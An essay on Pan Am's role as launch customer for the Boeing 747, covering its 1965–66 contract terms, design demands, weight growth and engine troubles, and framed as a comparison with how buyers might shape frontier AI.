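# Pan Am and the Boeing 747: how one early customer shaped a new technology, and whether frontier AI could be shaped the same way

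## How Pan Am came to order the 747, and on what terms

The Boeing 747 is a long-range jet airliner, the first with a cabin wide enough for two aisles. Boeing built 1,574 of them between 1968 and 2023. The first customer was Pan American World Airways (Pan Am), the leading American airline on international routes. Pan Am ordered 25 in April 1966, before the plane's engine existed and almost three years before any 747 flew. It also took a larger part in the design than airlines usually do. The order is a well-recorded example of what happens to a new technology when one customer commits first and helps to design it.

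Juan Trippe, Pan Am's founder and chairman, made the decision for the airline. He had made a similar bet in 1955, when, according to Heppenheimer's *The Space Shuttle Decision* (1999), he opened the jet age with a $269 million order for Boeing 707s and Douglas DC-8s. His counterpart at Boeing was its president, William Allen, a lawyer by training. Joe Sutter, a Boeing engineer, led the design team. Pratt & Whitney, which then had about 90 percent of the market for jetliner engines already in production, supplied the engines.

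Pan Am and Boeing had worked closely together before. After the Second World War, Pan Am was a "virtual design partner" on Boeing's Stratocruiser, a four-engine propeller airliner, according to *The Jet Makers*, a history of the American aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972. Passengers liked the aircraft, but Boeing sold only 55 and lost money on it.

### How airlines bought new aircraft in the 1960s

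A manufacturer could not safely pay to develop a new airliner until it had buyers, but airlines were slow to commit to an aircraft that nobody had built. *The Jet Makers* describes how American airlines and manufacturers in the early 1950s each waited for the other to act first on jets. Their caution was reasonable, because even Boeing's 707, a great commercial success, did not break even until 1964, twelve and a half years after Boeing started work on it. A launch customer ends the wait by placing the first firm order, which leads the manufacturer to commit to building the aircraft.

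The two companies would begin with a letter of intent, a preliminary agreement that fixed the main aims and terms and left the details to their engineers and lawyers. A binding purchase contract followed, with a full specification attached. In it the manufacturer gave performance guarantees, promising measurable results such as range, speed or weight, and a remedy for the airline if the aircraft missed them. After that, the manufacturer needed a change order, a written amendment approved by the airline, to alter the specification. The airline paid part of the price in instalments, called advance payments, while the aircraft was still in development.

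Before the new model could carry paying passengers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had to approve the design and issue a type certificate. Heppenheimer explains that, because of this requirement, Boeing had to pay for a factory, a workforce, the first few aircraft and about a year of flight tests, plus interest on whatever it had borrowed, before it could deliver aircraft in quantity and collect what the airlines still owed.

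Much of what a manufacturer could promise depended on weight and engine power. An aircraft's maximum take-off weight is the most it may weigh at the start of take-off, including its structure, fuel, passengers and cargo. If the structure turns out a thousand pounds heavier than planned, the airline must leave behind a thousand pounds of fuel and lose range, or the same weight of passengers and freight and lose income. Raising the limit avoids this, but usually requires more powerful engines.

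In 1965, engine makers were developing a stronger engine, the high-bypass turbofan. It is a jet engine with a very large fan at the front that sends most of the air around the hot core instead of through it. The fan acts as a fast propeller and gives more thrust for less fuel, with less noise. Engineers describe these engines by their bypass ratio, the amount of air that goes around the core divided by the amount that goes through it.

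### From the talks of 1965 to the first passengers

In *747*, Blake and Borger (2000), who both worked on the purchase for Pan Am, say that in the spring of 1965 the airline wanted only a somewhat larger 707. John Borger, its chief engineer, went with colleagues to ask Pratt & Whitney for more power from the existing engine. At the end of the meeting, Pratt & Whitney described a far bigger engine, with 41,000 pounds of thrust, which it was offering to the Air Force for a huge military transport, the C-5A. Pan Am then stopped considering a stretched 707. If such an engine was coming, somebody would build an airliner around it, and Trippe did not want to buy an aircraft that would soon be obsolete.

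Traffic forecasts also favoured a large aircraft. Trippe later told reporters that he expected air travel to grow by 70 percent in five years, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *25 Boeing 747 Jet Transports*. That is about 11 percent a year, in line with the 10 to 12 percent that Heppenheimer reports for the preceding years. Boeing's planners sized an airliner for the market they expected four years after it entered service, and at those growth rates an aircraft delivered in 1970 needed 350 to 375 seats.

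Almost everyone in the industry expected the supersonic transport (SST), a faster-than-sound airliner then being developed on both sides of the Atlantic, to take over the long passenger routes from about 1975. The 747 would carry passengers until then and, as the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Coming Into Focus* explains, mostly freight afterward. Trippe insisted that the 747 be easy to convert to cargo because of this forecast, which proved wrong.

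The famous scene in the story is a fishing trip. The Pan Am Historical Foundation's *A Good Problem to Have* sets it in Alaska in August 1965, where Trippe tells Allen "If you build it, I'll buy it!" and Allen replies in kind. JPB Transconsulting's *The Pan Am Series*, which draws on several histories of the airline, puts the two men on a boat in Puget Sound, words the exchange differently and calls it "legend". That is probably right, at least if the story means that the two men settled the matter between themselves that summer, because Pan Am was still considering other manufacturers at the end of September. On September 30, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation, Pan Am's Frank Gledhill was in California, ready to sign with Douglas for preliminary work on a big jet. The same day, a Boeing team was presenting its own proposal to Borger's group in New York when news came that Lockheed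 had beaten Boeing and Douglas to the C-5A contract. Within minutes, Trippe was on the telephone to Lockheed, asking about a civilian version.

Boeing got the business all the same. Allen and Trippe signed the letter of intent on 22 December 1965. The aircraft Boeing promised in it had these characteristics:

- a maximum take-off weight of about 550,000 pounds
- a range of 5,100 nautical miles, or roughly 5,900 ordinary miles
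- a cruising speed of Mach 0.90, nine-tenths of the speed of sound
- room for about 350 to 400 passengers

Accounts differ on the cruising height, which Blake and Borger put at 35,000 feet and the Pan Am Historical Foundation at 45,000. The Foundation also gives exact seat numbers, 354 in mixed classes or 490 in all-economy seating. The aircraft was to use any airport that already handled the 707 or the DC-8. Each would cost $15 million to $18 million, depending on how Pan Am wanted it fitted out. Whether one aircraft could do all this depended on a weight that Boeing had only estimated and an engine still in development.

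Even the choice of engine was open. The letter of intent named a General Electric design related to the C-5A's engine, but General Electric told Boeing and Pan Am that it could not develop a second version and still meet its commitments to the Air Force. Rolls-Royce offered an engine but could not meet the delivery dates. Pratt & Whitney, which had lost the military competition, proposed a new engine, the JT9D. Unusually, it had no military order behind it; the Air Force had funded the early development of most new engines. The JT9D had a bypass ratio of 5.5 to 1, against 8 to 1 for General Electric's engine, and performed better at high altitude. Pan Am's engineers found that the aircraft could carry the same payload at a take-off weight 20,000 to 30,000 pounds lower with the JT9D than with General Electric's engine. Boeing committed to Pratt & Whitney, and Pan Am agreed.

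Trippe then had to win over the government. In the spring of 1966, President Lyndon Johnson was worried about inflation and wanted companies to spend less. According to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *A New Technology Airplane*, Trippe approached him at a White House dinner on 30 March and met him in the Oval Office two days later for about twenty minutes. He argued that the 747 would create jobs across the country and earn foreign currency through exports. Johnson sent him to the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, who asked why the C-5A could not also serve as an airliner. Trippe persuaded him that it could not.

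Pan Am and Boeing signed the contract on 13 April 1966, for 23 passenger aircraft and two freighters. The December figures had already slipped. Heppenheimer gives the planned take-off weight that April as 655,000 pounds, with Boeing expecting 680,000, and 680,000 is the figure that Pan Am and Boeing announced. Boeing's board approved the programme on 25 July, and with it spending that would reach $2 billion, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Two Very Big Jobs*. (The Foundation also has Sutter joining in August 1966. That looks too late, since in Heppenheimer's account he was in line to lead the project from the day Boeing lost the C-5A.)

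The first 747 left the factory on 30 September 1968 and flew on 9 February 1969. Pan Am accepted its first aircraft on 12 December 1969, under a provisional certificate that allowed the airline to train crews, and the FAA issued the type certificate on 31 December. The first flight with paying passengers, from New York to London, was scheduled to leave on the evening of 21 January 1970. An engine overheated, Pan Am brought up a spare aircraft, and the flight departed at 1:52 the next morning, four years and one month after the letter of intent.

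### Who carried which risk

Pan Am's order was the largest any airline had placed, but sources disagree on its value. The usual figure is $525 million. Heppenheimer gives $531 million, Judy Rumerman's essay *The Boeing 747* gives $550 million, and Pan Am's annual report for 1967 gave $600 million, according to JPB Transconsulting's *Pan Am Series*. Some of these totals may include spare engines and parts, though that is a guess. Even the lowest comes to $21 million an aircraft, well above the range in the letter of intent.

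Pan Am could afford this only if the aircraft paid for itself. In 1966 the airline made a profit of $83.7 million on revenues of $841 million. That profit was more than 60 percent higher than the year before, yet the order was worth more than six times as much. Pan Am planned to fund the order with its own cash, bank credit, loans from institutions and convertible debentures (bonds that the holder can exchange for shares). It also had to pay for spare engines, ground equipment and bigger terminals. By January 1970, when Pan Am had raised its order to 33 aircraft, Time put the whole commitment at $1 billion.

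Airlines normally paid a quarter of an aircraft's price in advance and the rest on delivery, according to both *The Jet Makers* and Heppenheimer, but for the 747 they paid half in advance. Pan Am's half was due six months before the first delivery. That was around the middle of 1969, when the aircraft had no type certificate and nobody could be sure when it would get one. Heppenheimer puts Pan Am's advance at up to $275 million. Boeing was worth about $375 million when the two companies made their first agreement, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation, so Pan Am was to advance up to about 70 percent of the manufacturer's value. That made it something close to a financier of the project, alongside the investors who bought $420 million of Boeing's notes, debentures and shares in 1966 and the banks that opened a $400 million line of credit. It also tied the airline to Boeing's survival,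 because if Boeing had collapsed in the autumn of 1969, Pan Am would have had up to $275 million tied up in aircraft it could not fly.

Boeing carried the technical risk. Its contract with Pan Am made it entirely responsible for meeting the airline's performance requirements, including for the engine, because Boeing held the contract with Pratt & Whitney. This guarantee was tested at the end of 1969, when engine casings were bending out of round in flight, making the engines burn extra fuel. Pan Am took its first aircraft anyway, but held back part of the price until the corrective parts arrived. Robert Blake, its representative at the factory, remembers the negotiations going on "at a much higher salary level" than his own. Such a remedy covers some of the cost of a shortfall, but the airline still has to run its timetable with the aircraft it receives.

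Boeing risked even more relative to its size. Its spending of $2 billion was more than five times what the company was worth at the start. Estimates of its exposure differ. *Time* put the risk at $1 billion, while *The Jet Makers* puts the programme at over $1.6 billion, of which suppliers and subcontractors accounted for $600 million. On any of these figures, the 747 would probably have put Boeing out of business if only Pan Am had bought it.

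For that reason Boeing could withdraw. It was to name a firm price by 1 March 1966 and then had five months to judge whether the market was big enough. The Pan Am Historical Foundation also mentions a September deadline, with a penalty if Boeing withdrew. According to the foundation's summary, the New York Times reported in April that "the parties" had four months to back out, which would mean that Pan Am could leave too. These deadlines all fall in August or September 1966, but the foundation judges that by July too much already depended on the deal to stop it. Boeing had chosen a 780-acre site for the new factory at Everett, north of Seattle, in June, and by the time the board voted in July, other airlines had begun to order and the first production parts were ready.

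In return for going first, Pan Am got the earliest places on the production line. The letter of intent reserved the first five aircraft for it, and the agreed schedule called for two to arrive before certification, for training, and the rest of the 25 by the summer of 1970. *The Jet Makers* explains that an airline that alone had better equipment could cut deeply into its competitors' business. Trippe had used this advantage in 1955, when he ordered both new American jets and secured all of the initial production. With the 747, the head start was short. Najeeb Halaby, who was running Pan Am by January 1970, expected the aircraft to bring a quick and temporary profit that year, before competitors had fleets of their own in 1971. But between February and May 1970, other airlines were already taking up to three 747s a month, while Pan Am took four.

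Boeing also promised Pan Am a small percentage of its profits on the 747 once it had sold 150, in recognition of the risk the airline was taking. The money involved was minor, but Pan Am would collect it only if Boeing sold the aircraft widely, including to Pan Am's competitors. This gave Pan Am at least some reason to want a design that suited other airlines too.

### Three views of the order, and the question about AI

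Admirers of the deal say that a demanding first customer made the 747 possible and improved it. Critics blame the two companies' dependence on each other for the troubles after 1966, when overweight aircraft, late engines and debt brought Boeing close to bankruptcy and left Pan Am badly exposed. Sceptics think Pan Am's influence has been exaggerated, because the military transport contest, the new engines and Boeing's own engineers had already settled much of the design. They disagree about whether Pan Am was merely the launch customer or also a dominant early buyer, meaning a customer whose early commitment is so large that without it the maker would not build the product or would design it differently.

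The same distinction matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Could one large customer steer the design of these models, as Pan Am is supposed to have steered the 747? Or could a few frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do so? The answer depends on who the buyer really is, who else can refuse a design, how far rivals correct the first order, and whether a buyer can specify in advance what it will get.

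## The case for a demanding first customer

Pan Am's admirers argue that its order gave Boeing, Boeing's lenders and other airlines a reason to commit money, and that Pan Am knew things about long-distance flying that Boeing did not. Joe Sutter largely agreed with the first claim. In *The "Father of the 747"*, an interview with Chavanne (2006), he said of Trippe and Allen, "If they hadn't been in place, the 747 wouldn't have happened." He thought that people who studied the question as thoroughly as companies do now would have decided that the aircraft was not worth the effort.

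### How one order led to others

A very large airliner was hard to finance in 1966 because nobody could show that it would sell. Boeing had traffic forecasts, but these did not commit anyone to buy. A signed order was better evidence, especially from Pan Am, which carried more international passengers than all other American airlines combined. The order also put pressure on those airlines, which had to decide whether to buy the jet too or let Pan Am be the only one flying it.

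In December 1965 a lender could have seen only a letter of intent from one airline. Heppenheimer counts 28 more aircraft ordered by five other airlines in the three months after Pan Am signed its order, for a total of 53 by about the time Boeing's board voted. At Pan Am's price, those 53 aircraft were worth about $1.1 billion. Since buyers of the 747 paid half before delivery, Boeing could expect roughly $550 million from airlines while it was still building and testing, more than a quarter of the $2 billion it would spend.

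According to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Introducing a New Era in Aviation!*, Pan Am also helped Boeing sell the 747 to foreign airlines because it feared that countries without 747s of their own would shut Pan Am out. That fear gave it a much stronger reason to want its rivals to own the aircraft than the small share of profits Boeing had promised it.

### Why an expert user may know more than the maker

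Eric von Hippel's work supports the claim about knowledge with a theory. His *Lead Users* (1986) argued that most potential buyers of a very novel product cannot give its maker accurate advice, because they have no experience of the conditions in which they would use it. He suggested asking "lead users" instead. His *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988) describes them as users who face a need months or years before most of the market does, and who would benefit significantly from a solution. Meeting the need early gives them experience that other buyers lack, and because they expect to gain from a solution, they have probably already tried to find one.

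Pan Am fits this description fairly well. It carried nearly six million passengers in 1965, was on course to carry more than ten million in 1969, and stood to profit if it could carry them more cheaply. It also had experience as a first customer. A 1968 company brochure, which the Pan Am Historical Foundation quotes, describes a policy of taking part in aircraft design "from start to finish" and lists earlier types that Pan Am was first to acquire, from the Sikorsky S-40 flying boat to the Boeing 707.

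Von Hippel and his colleague Glen Urban tested the theory on software for laying out printed circuit boards. They surveyed 136 users and found 38 who were designing denser boards than the rest and were less satisfied with the software available. Of these 38, 87 percent had built their own systems, compared with 1 percent of the others. Experts from five such firms then designed the best system they could, using only features that at least one of them already had working. When 71 users compared it with three alternatives, 79 percent put it first and 5 percent chose the best product then on sale. Users still preferred the new system to that product even when the new system cost twice as much.

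Von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) argues that some information is "sticky", meaning that it is costly to move from where it arose. An airline learns what goes wrong on long routes by flying them, and it cannot easily write all of this down for a manufacturer. The manufacturer's greater knowledge of structures and production is just as hard to pass on. A user also wants whatever suits its own work best, while a manufacturer can save money by reusing what it already has or by choosing what other customers will want too.

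Von Hippel's innovating users often avoid this conflict by building the product themselves, but no airline could build a 747, so Pan Am had to rely on Boeing. This created what economists call agency costs: the buyer's expense of monitoring the maker, the maker's expense of binding itself to the buyer's interests, and the loss that remains when the buyer still does not get quite what it wanted.

Lead-user theory supports Pan Am's case only up to a point. Von Hippel acknowledges that lead users' needs typically differ from those of the later market, although the two groups happened to agree about circuit boards. Pan Am had worked closely with Boeing on the Stratocruiser, but the aircraft was not a commercial success. Lead users' thinking is also as limited by familiar experience as anyone else's. Their experience is valuable because they already have needs that others will have later, but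 Pan Am was planning for a future of supersonic travel that never came. The circuit-board study also combined input from five firms and then tested their design on ordinary users, whereas Boeing was listening to one airline above the others.

### Pan Am's people inside Boeing

Robert Blake arrived in Seattle in July 1967 as Pan Am's resident representative. The Everett factory was then an empty shell, apart from a walled-off corner with a full-size model of the aircraft. For the next three years he travelled between Everett and Boeing's sites at Renton and Boeing Field. Pan Am also had a resident project engineer, Shep Cronier, with an office at the plant where Boeing's designers worked. Once Everett began to make parts, Pan Am stationed a chief inspector there, and at full production the airline had nearly 20 inspectors working in shifts.

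Boeing reviewed every major system with all its 747 customers before it finished the drawings. Pan Am went further and had its own specialists sit down with the Boeing engineer at his drawing board. Blake recalls that they did not always get their way, but had "a pretty good batting average". This was a sensible way to deal with sticky information, because it put the specialists who had it next to the engineer doing the design. There was also a lot to settle in conversation, since Sutter told Chavanne that the specification for a commercial aircraft runs to 50 pages, against thousands of documents for a military one.

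Pan Am had the formal power to approve change orders, but the process was looser in practice. The first change order grew as thick as the original specification, and as Blake remembers it, Pan Am did not approve it until the first aircraft was ready for delivery. Boeing must therefore have built much of that aircraft to changes that Pan Am had discussed but not yet signed.

Before accepting the aircraft, a Pan Am team checked every article of the specification by inspection, by test or from Boeing's data. Pan Am's crew made the first acceptance flight on 22 November 1969, and it lasted 26 minutes. After a loud bang, a fire warning came on for one engine. The crew shut it down and found that its cowling was missing. The cause was a broken fuel line, and a service bulletin later rerouted the line. After two more flights, Pan Am took the aircraft but held back part of the price for the engine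 fixes.

Those fixes show that Pan Am's experts could miss things. The engine casings were bending because the engines hung from their rear fittings instead of the front ones. Boeing had asked for this arrangement to save weight, and Pan Am had agreed. A yoke fixed the problem by moving the load to the front fittings, but it added about 150 pounds per engine.

### What Pan Am asked for

Pan Am's most consequential demand concerned cargo. Trippe required that the 747 be easy to convert to freight, so Pan Am's engineers insisted that it take containers 8 feet wide and 8 feet high, a standard size on ships, trains and trucks. They wanted the containers loaded through the nose because they thought a hinged tail or a side door unsuitable. Two such containers side by side measure 16 feet by 8, and the smallest circle that can hold them is just under 18 feet across (the square root of 16² + 8²).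 Heppenheimer gives the fuselage width as 21 feet, and structure and clearance presumably account for the difference.

A circle of that size also fit nine or ten seats across, with two aisles. It replaced the narrow double-decker that Boeing had first proposed and left more room for freight under the floor. Boeing put the cockpit above the main deck so that the nose could open and a container breaking loose in a hard landing would not crush the crew. Laurence Kuter, who headed Trippe's technical staff, called the passengers' comfort a "by-product" of the containers (*The great gamble*, 1973, quoted by the Pan Am Historical Foundation).

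Making the 747 convertible to a freighter added weight, because the aircraft needed a stronger floor and landing gear. Pan Am wanted the feature because it expected supersonic jets to take over most of the passengers. Twin-engined jets did so instead, but convertibility still proved useful. In January 2026 at least 427 Boeing 747s were still active, and the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Industry-Altering Aircraft* reports that the vast majority were freighters. Pan Am predicted the 747's later use correctly but for the wrong reason, so at least some of this was luck.

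Trippe's best-known request was for the upstairs lounge. The streamlined casing behind the raised cockpit left an empty space, which Sutter wanted for air-conditioning ducts and Pan Am's John Borger expected to become a rest area for the crew. Trippe saw the space when he visited the full-size model and decided it should be for passengers. He remembered the cocktail lounge on the Stratocruiser, which travellers had loved. The lounge and its spiral staircase added 4,420 pounds to the plane's weight and $200,000 to its price.

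The lounge cost about 1 percent of what Pan Am was paying for each aircraft, but its weight was harder to justify. It weighed as much as 22 passengers, at 200 pounds each with baggage, and the first-class passengers who used it already had seats downstairs. They did like it, though. Time's *Jumbo Beats the Gremlins*, on the aircraft's early months in service, describes passengers wandering the aisles and invading the lounge. Later versions of the 747 turned the space into a passenger deck with seats that airlines could sell.

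Pan Am also required the 747 to use the 707's airports. The airline flew around the world and could not wait for dozens of governments to extend their runways. Sutter's team responded with elaborate flaps on the front and rear edges of the wing. But Borger says that as the aircraft grew heavier, the runway it needed for take-off rose to 11,750 feet, which worked against Pan Am's requirement.

It is harder to say who deserves credit for the four hydraulic systems. Hydraulic pressure moves an aircraft's control surfaces, and the 747 was so big that a pilot could not move any of them by muscle alone. The smaller 727 had two systems. Boeing and Pan Am argued over whether the 747 should have three or four, and in Borger's account they "jointly settled on four" despite the extra weight. Sutter explained the decision to Chavanne without mentioning Pan Am. He said the aircraft he had watched as a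 boy had made him determined to build ones that could survive when things went wrong.

An accident in San Francisco on 30 July 1971 showed the value of the fourth system. Pan Am's Flight 845 was leaving for Tokyo. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Pan American World Airways Inc., Boeing 747, N747PA* (1972), the crew had calculated take-off speeds for a runway that turned out to be closed. They switched to a shorter runway and a different flap setting but did not reset the speeds. Pan Am's dispatch office also wrongly told them they had 9,500 feet of runway from their starting point. They should have raised the nose at 157 knots, but their instruments were still set for 164. The first officer called for it at 160 or 161 only because the end of the runway was coming up so fast.

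The aircraft struck the approach lights beyond the runway. Pieces of the metal structure came up through the cabin floor and seriously injured two passengers, and three of the four hydraulic systems failed at once. With the fourth, the crew flew for an hour and 42 minutes, dumped fuel and landed. All 218 people on board survived what SFO Museum's *Lessons from Pan Am Flight 845* calls the first major accident involving a 747, although 27 more passengers suffered injuries in the evacuation. It does not follow that an aircraft with three systems would have crashed, since Boeing would have laid out the pipes differently, but there was nothing left to spare. (Borger tells this as the story of a pilot sent to the wrong runway. In the NTSB's account, the crew's speeds and Pan Am's own dispatchers had a good deal to do with it.)

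Borger's account suggests that Pan Am also settled how many inertial navigation units the 747 would carry. These units calculate an aircraft's position from its own movements, without radio signals, and they removed the need for a navigator on the 747. Pan Am wanted three units rather than two so that the crew had a backup far from home, where replacing a failed unit would have caused a delay. An airline is likely to know the cost of such a delay better than a manufacturer does.

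### The flaps and the wiring

Pan Am's clearest victory over Boeing came in June 1967. Early that year, Borger had learned that the empty aircraft was 11,000 pounds over its planned weight, and the excess soon grew to 20,000 pounds. He went to Seattle to ask for a review. Boeing's team eventually gave him a list of weight savings, the largest of which came from a simpler set of wing flaps.

Flaps are panels that extend from the rear of the wing to increase lift at low speed. Boeing had designed the 747's flaps with three slots, which let air through from below to keep the flow over the panels smooth when they are steeply angled. Changing to two slots would save 1,700 pounds of weight. Borger asked how this would affect the stall speed on approach, the speed below which the wing can no longer hold the aircraft up. Boeing had guaranteed that speed, and its team said the change would raise it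 by 8 knots.

Pilots normally approach at about 1.3 times the stall speed, so raising the stall speed by 8 knots raises the approach speed by roughly 10. An aircraft that would otherwise approach at 140 knots then has about 15 percent more energy to lose after touchdown, because energy rises with the square of speed. It needs a longer runway or harder braking, and the pilot has less time to correct a mistake. In return, Boeing would have saved about a quarter of 1 percent of the take-off weight it had planned in April 1966.

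Borger told Boeing this was unacceptable. Trippe and Harold Gray, who later succeeded Trippe as chairman, backed Borger, and Boeing kept the three-slot flaps. Borger believed the 747's low landing speed contributed to its good safety record. This is plausible, but he was judging his own decision, and nobody can compare the record with that of a 747 with simpler flaps.

Pan Am's position was also a little awkward, because the lounge weighed more than two and a half times what the simpler flaps would have saved. Pan Am could have offered to give up the lounge, but it did not have to, because Boeing had guaranteed the aircraft's performance and was therefore responsible for the excess weight.

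But Pan Am lost its argument against Boeing's plan for the cabin wiring. Boeing wanted to replace the separate wires for passenger entertainment and call buttons with a multiplex system, which sends many signals over shared wires and would save more than 600 pounds of weight. Once the aircraft was in service, call buttons sometimes flashed in unison throughout the cabin. According to a Pan Am newsletter quoted by the Pan Am Historical Foundation, explosions on the soundtrack of *Ice Station Zebra* set off the reading lights. Borger says that these faults took at least a year to fix and that both companies paid for them.

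He does not explain why Pan Am could stop one change and not the other. The most likely reason is that the flaps affected a speed Boeing had guaranteed in the contract, while probably nobody had thought to guarantee how the call buttons worked. If so, Pan Am's expertise had the most influence when Borger could point to a number in the contract. Otherwise, his specialists had to persuade Boeing, and sometimes they failed.

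### Would anyone else have built it?

Pan Am's admirers still have to show that nobody else was likely to have produced much the same aircraft without it. The Pan Am Historical Foundation says no other airline had the status and credibility to make the 747 happen, but an organisation devoted to Pan Am's memory might be expected to say so. Sutter's opinion carries more weight because he worked for Boeing, although he gave Allen as much credit as Trippe.

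Other manufacturers' airliners provide some better evidence. Douglas and Lockheed brought out wide-body airliners after the 747 entered service, and both were smaller and slower. They suggest what airlines might have bought if Pan Am had not insisted on something so large. The 747's size also seems to have lowered costs. Time reported that Trans World Airlines calculated a cost of 2.3 cents per passenger-mile on the 747, compared with 2.7 cents on the 707 or DC-8. That is a saving of about 15 percent, though the new engines must account for part of it.

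On the other hand, five airlines ordered 28 very large aircraft within three months, so some of them had probably already been thinking about big jets. Without Pan Am, one of them might have placed the first order a few years later, perhaps for a smaller design. It is much harder to name another airline that would have ordered 25 aircraft of this size in April 1966 and paid half the price before they were certified to fly.

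## The case against depending on one early buyer

Critics object to the same commitment that Pan Am's admirers praise. Pan Am, Boeing and Pratt & Whitney had promised one another an aircraft, an engine and a delivery date before anyone had built either machine. The date stayed fixed even as the design grew heavier, and problems at one company soon spread to the other two. According to *Big time*, a book chapter on the first wide-body jets, their combined commitments made the 747 the largest private-sector project up to that time. Boeing first expected to spend $750 million before the aircraft carried paying passengers, but probably spent $2 billion. Pratt & Whitney had perhaps $1 billion at stake.

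### How the aircraft outgrew its engine

A new feature on an aircraft usually adds more than its own weight. Extra seats need a longer fuselage, the additional passengers need larger galleys, and the galleys need stronger structure. The aircraft burns more fuel to carry all this, and that fuel adds to its takeoff weight. Eventually it needs a bigger wing, stronger landing gear or more thrust, which usually add more weight.

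The 747 grew heavier between 1965 and 1967, partly because of Pan Am's requests. Trippe's lounge added more than two tons. Borger recalls that Trippe and Boeing's Ed Wells agreed to lengthen the fuselage by 80 inches, and Heppenheimer describes the tons of galleys and bracing that came with the extra seats. The British airline BOAC also warned that London's noise rules would require quieter engines, so Boeing put half a ton of sound-absorbing lining into the engine pods.

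Boeing let the aircraft grow because it was counting on a better engine. Pratt & Whitney planned to deliver the JT9D with 41,000 pounds of thrust in 1969 and a 44,000-pound version in 1972, which would get its extra power by running hotter. Boeing's managers, with strong encouragement from Pan Am, decided that Pratt & Whitney could produce the stronger engine much sooner.

Pratt & Whitney tried to catch up. In October 1966 it raised the turbine temperature slightly and got 42,000 pounds of thrust. It then strengthened the compressor and turbine so that the engine could spin faster, which raised the thrust to 43,500 pounds. Late in 1967 it offered 45,000 pounds with water injection, which sprays water into the air flowing through the engine. The water evaporates and makes the air cooler and denser, so the engine can burn more fuel in it. Pratt & Whitney now had a hotter, heavier and more complicated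 engine than the one it had first proposed, but it kept to the delivery schedule it had set a year and a half earlier.

The ratio of the four engines' total thrust to the aircraft's maximum take-off weight is one measure of how far the engine fell behind. For the aircraft in the letter of intent, this ratio is 4 × 41,000 ÷ 550,000, or 0.298.

| Stage | Maximum take-off weight (lb) | Thrust per engine (lb) | Thrust ÷ weight |
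|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent, December 1965 | 550,000 | 41,000 | 0.298 |
| Contract, April 1966 | 655,000 | 41,000 | 0.250 |
| 1967 weight, original engine | 710,000 | 41,000 | 0.231 |
| 1967 weight, strengthened engine | 710,000 | 43,500 | 0.245 |
| 1967 weight, with water injection | 710,000 | 45,000 | 0.254 |

The ratio matters most on the runway. With the same engines, a heavier aircraft accelerates more slowly, and with the same wing, it needs more speed to lift off. Each effect lengthens the take-off run roughly in proportion to weight, so an aircraft 29 percent heavier needs 1.29 × 1.29, or about 1.7, times as much runway. But Boeing enlarged the wing from 5,200 to 5,500 square feet. The larger wing and the 43,500-pound-thrust engine reduce the figure to about 1.5, ignoring drag and any change to the flaps.

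To keep the original ratio at 710,000 pounds, each engine would have needed nearly 53,000 pounds of thrust, about 9,000 more than Pratt & Whitney planned to offer even in 1972. But most of the fall in the ratio had already happened by April 1966, when Pan Am signed the contract and accepted 0.250. Water injection did little more than restore that ratio, and Pan Am seems to have started without its full benefit. According to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Superjet Challenges*, the engine on Pan Am's first 25 aircraft was certified at 43,500 pounds, which gives a ratio of 0.245.

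### What the extra weight cost Pan Am

In June 1967 Bruce Connelly, Boeing's vice-president of sales, wrote to Pan Am that the aircraft was on course to weigh 710,000 pounds. Pan Am would have to carry fewer passengers, which could cut its profit by up to $20,000 a flight, or accept too little range for several important overseas routes.

The $20,000 figure is plausible. Borger had heard of 20,000 pounds of excess weight, about the weight of 100 passengers with their baggage, so the loss works out to $200 a passenger. If all 25 aircraft had lost that much on one flight a day, Pan Am would have lost about $180 million a year, more than twice its 1966 profit. The actual loss would have been much lower, since $20,000 was the maximum and the aircraft needed a full load of fuel only on the longest routes. Still, the possible loss explains why Pan Am treated the letter as a crisis.

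Boeing hoped that Pan Am would accept the shortfall until better engines arrived, but Pan Am refused. In Kuter's words, the airline was convinced that "it was Boeing, not Pan Am, that became pregnant" with the 747, and that Boeing had to keep every promise in the contract. Pan Am also refused when Boeing asked it to pay for the stronger engine. Pratt & Whitney eventually absorbed the cost, although Boeing had guaranteed the aircraft's performance to Pan Am.

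A serious weakness of the arrangement was that neither Pan Am nor Boeing faced the full consequences of extra weight when it was added. Pan Am could encourage Boeing to let the aircraft grow because Boeing had guaranteed its performance, and Boeing could agree because it expected Pratt & Whitney to provide the thrust. Both companies also had little reason to ask for more time, because Pan Am wanted to fly the 747 before any other airline did and Boeing could not collect the rest of its money until it delivered.

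Pan Am did not get everything in the letter of intent either, despite its guarantees. At full weight the aircraft began its cruise at 31,600 feet instead of 35,000. Its guaranteed speed fell from Mach 0.90 to 0.877 after Boeing made the wing larger and swept it back less sharply.

### Engines that failed or came late

Pratt & Whitney first flew the JT9D in June 1968, on a borrowed B-52 bomber, only eight months before the 747's first flight. William Allen later said his clearest memory of the engines was that "they didn't work." Boeing used 87 of them to test the 747 and destroyed 60, according to the journalist John Newhouse, whom Heppenheimer quotes. At one point Boeing had four aircraft to test but so few working engines that it could fly only one at a time.

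The engines had several faults. When pilots moved the throttles quickly, the engines surged, meaning that the airflow through them broke down. Panels at the engine inlets cracked after relatively few hours of flight. In one ground test at high power, an engine's main shaft sheared in two, and the engine seized and badly damaged the pylon that held it. The Pan Am Historical Foundation reports that Pratt & Whitney had known the shaft might be weak and had not told Boeing. Boeing had guaranteed the engine's performance to Pan Am, but it had only one engine supplier and could not rely on that supplier to report a known fault. Boeing later considered turning to General Electric.

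The engine casings bent partly because of the weight problem, since the fault came from a weight-saving change to the mountings. Time reported that a casing bent by only a twentieth of an inch, but that this let hot gas leak around the turbine and raised fuel consumption by 5 percent. The fault appeared only after hundreds of hours in the air, so a hurried test programme was likely to find it late. By January 1970 Pratt & Whitney had a solution, but the new part would not be ready until Boeing had built its first 30 aircraft.

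Meanwhile the Everett factory kept building aircraft without engines. Boeing hung concrete blocks on the wings to stop the planes tipping over. Time counted 15 of these aircraft outside the plant in January 1970, and by March there were two dozen.

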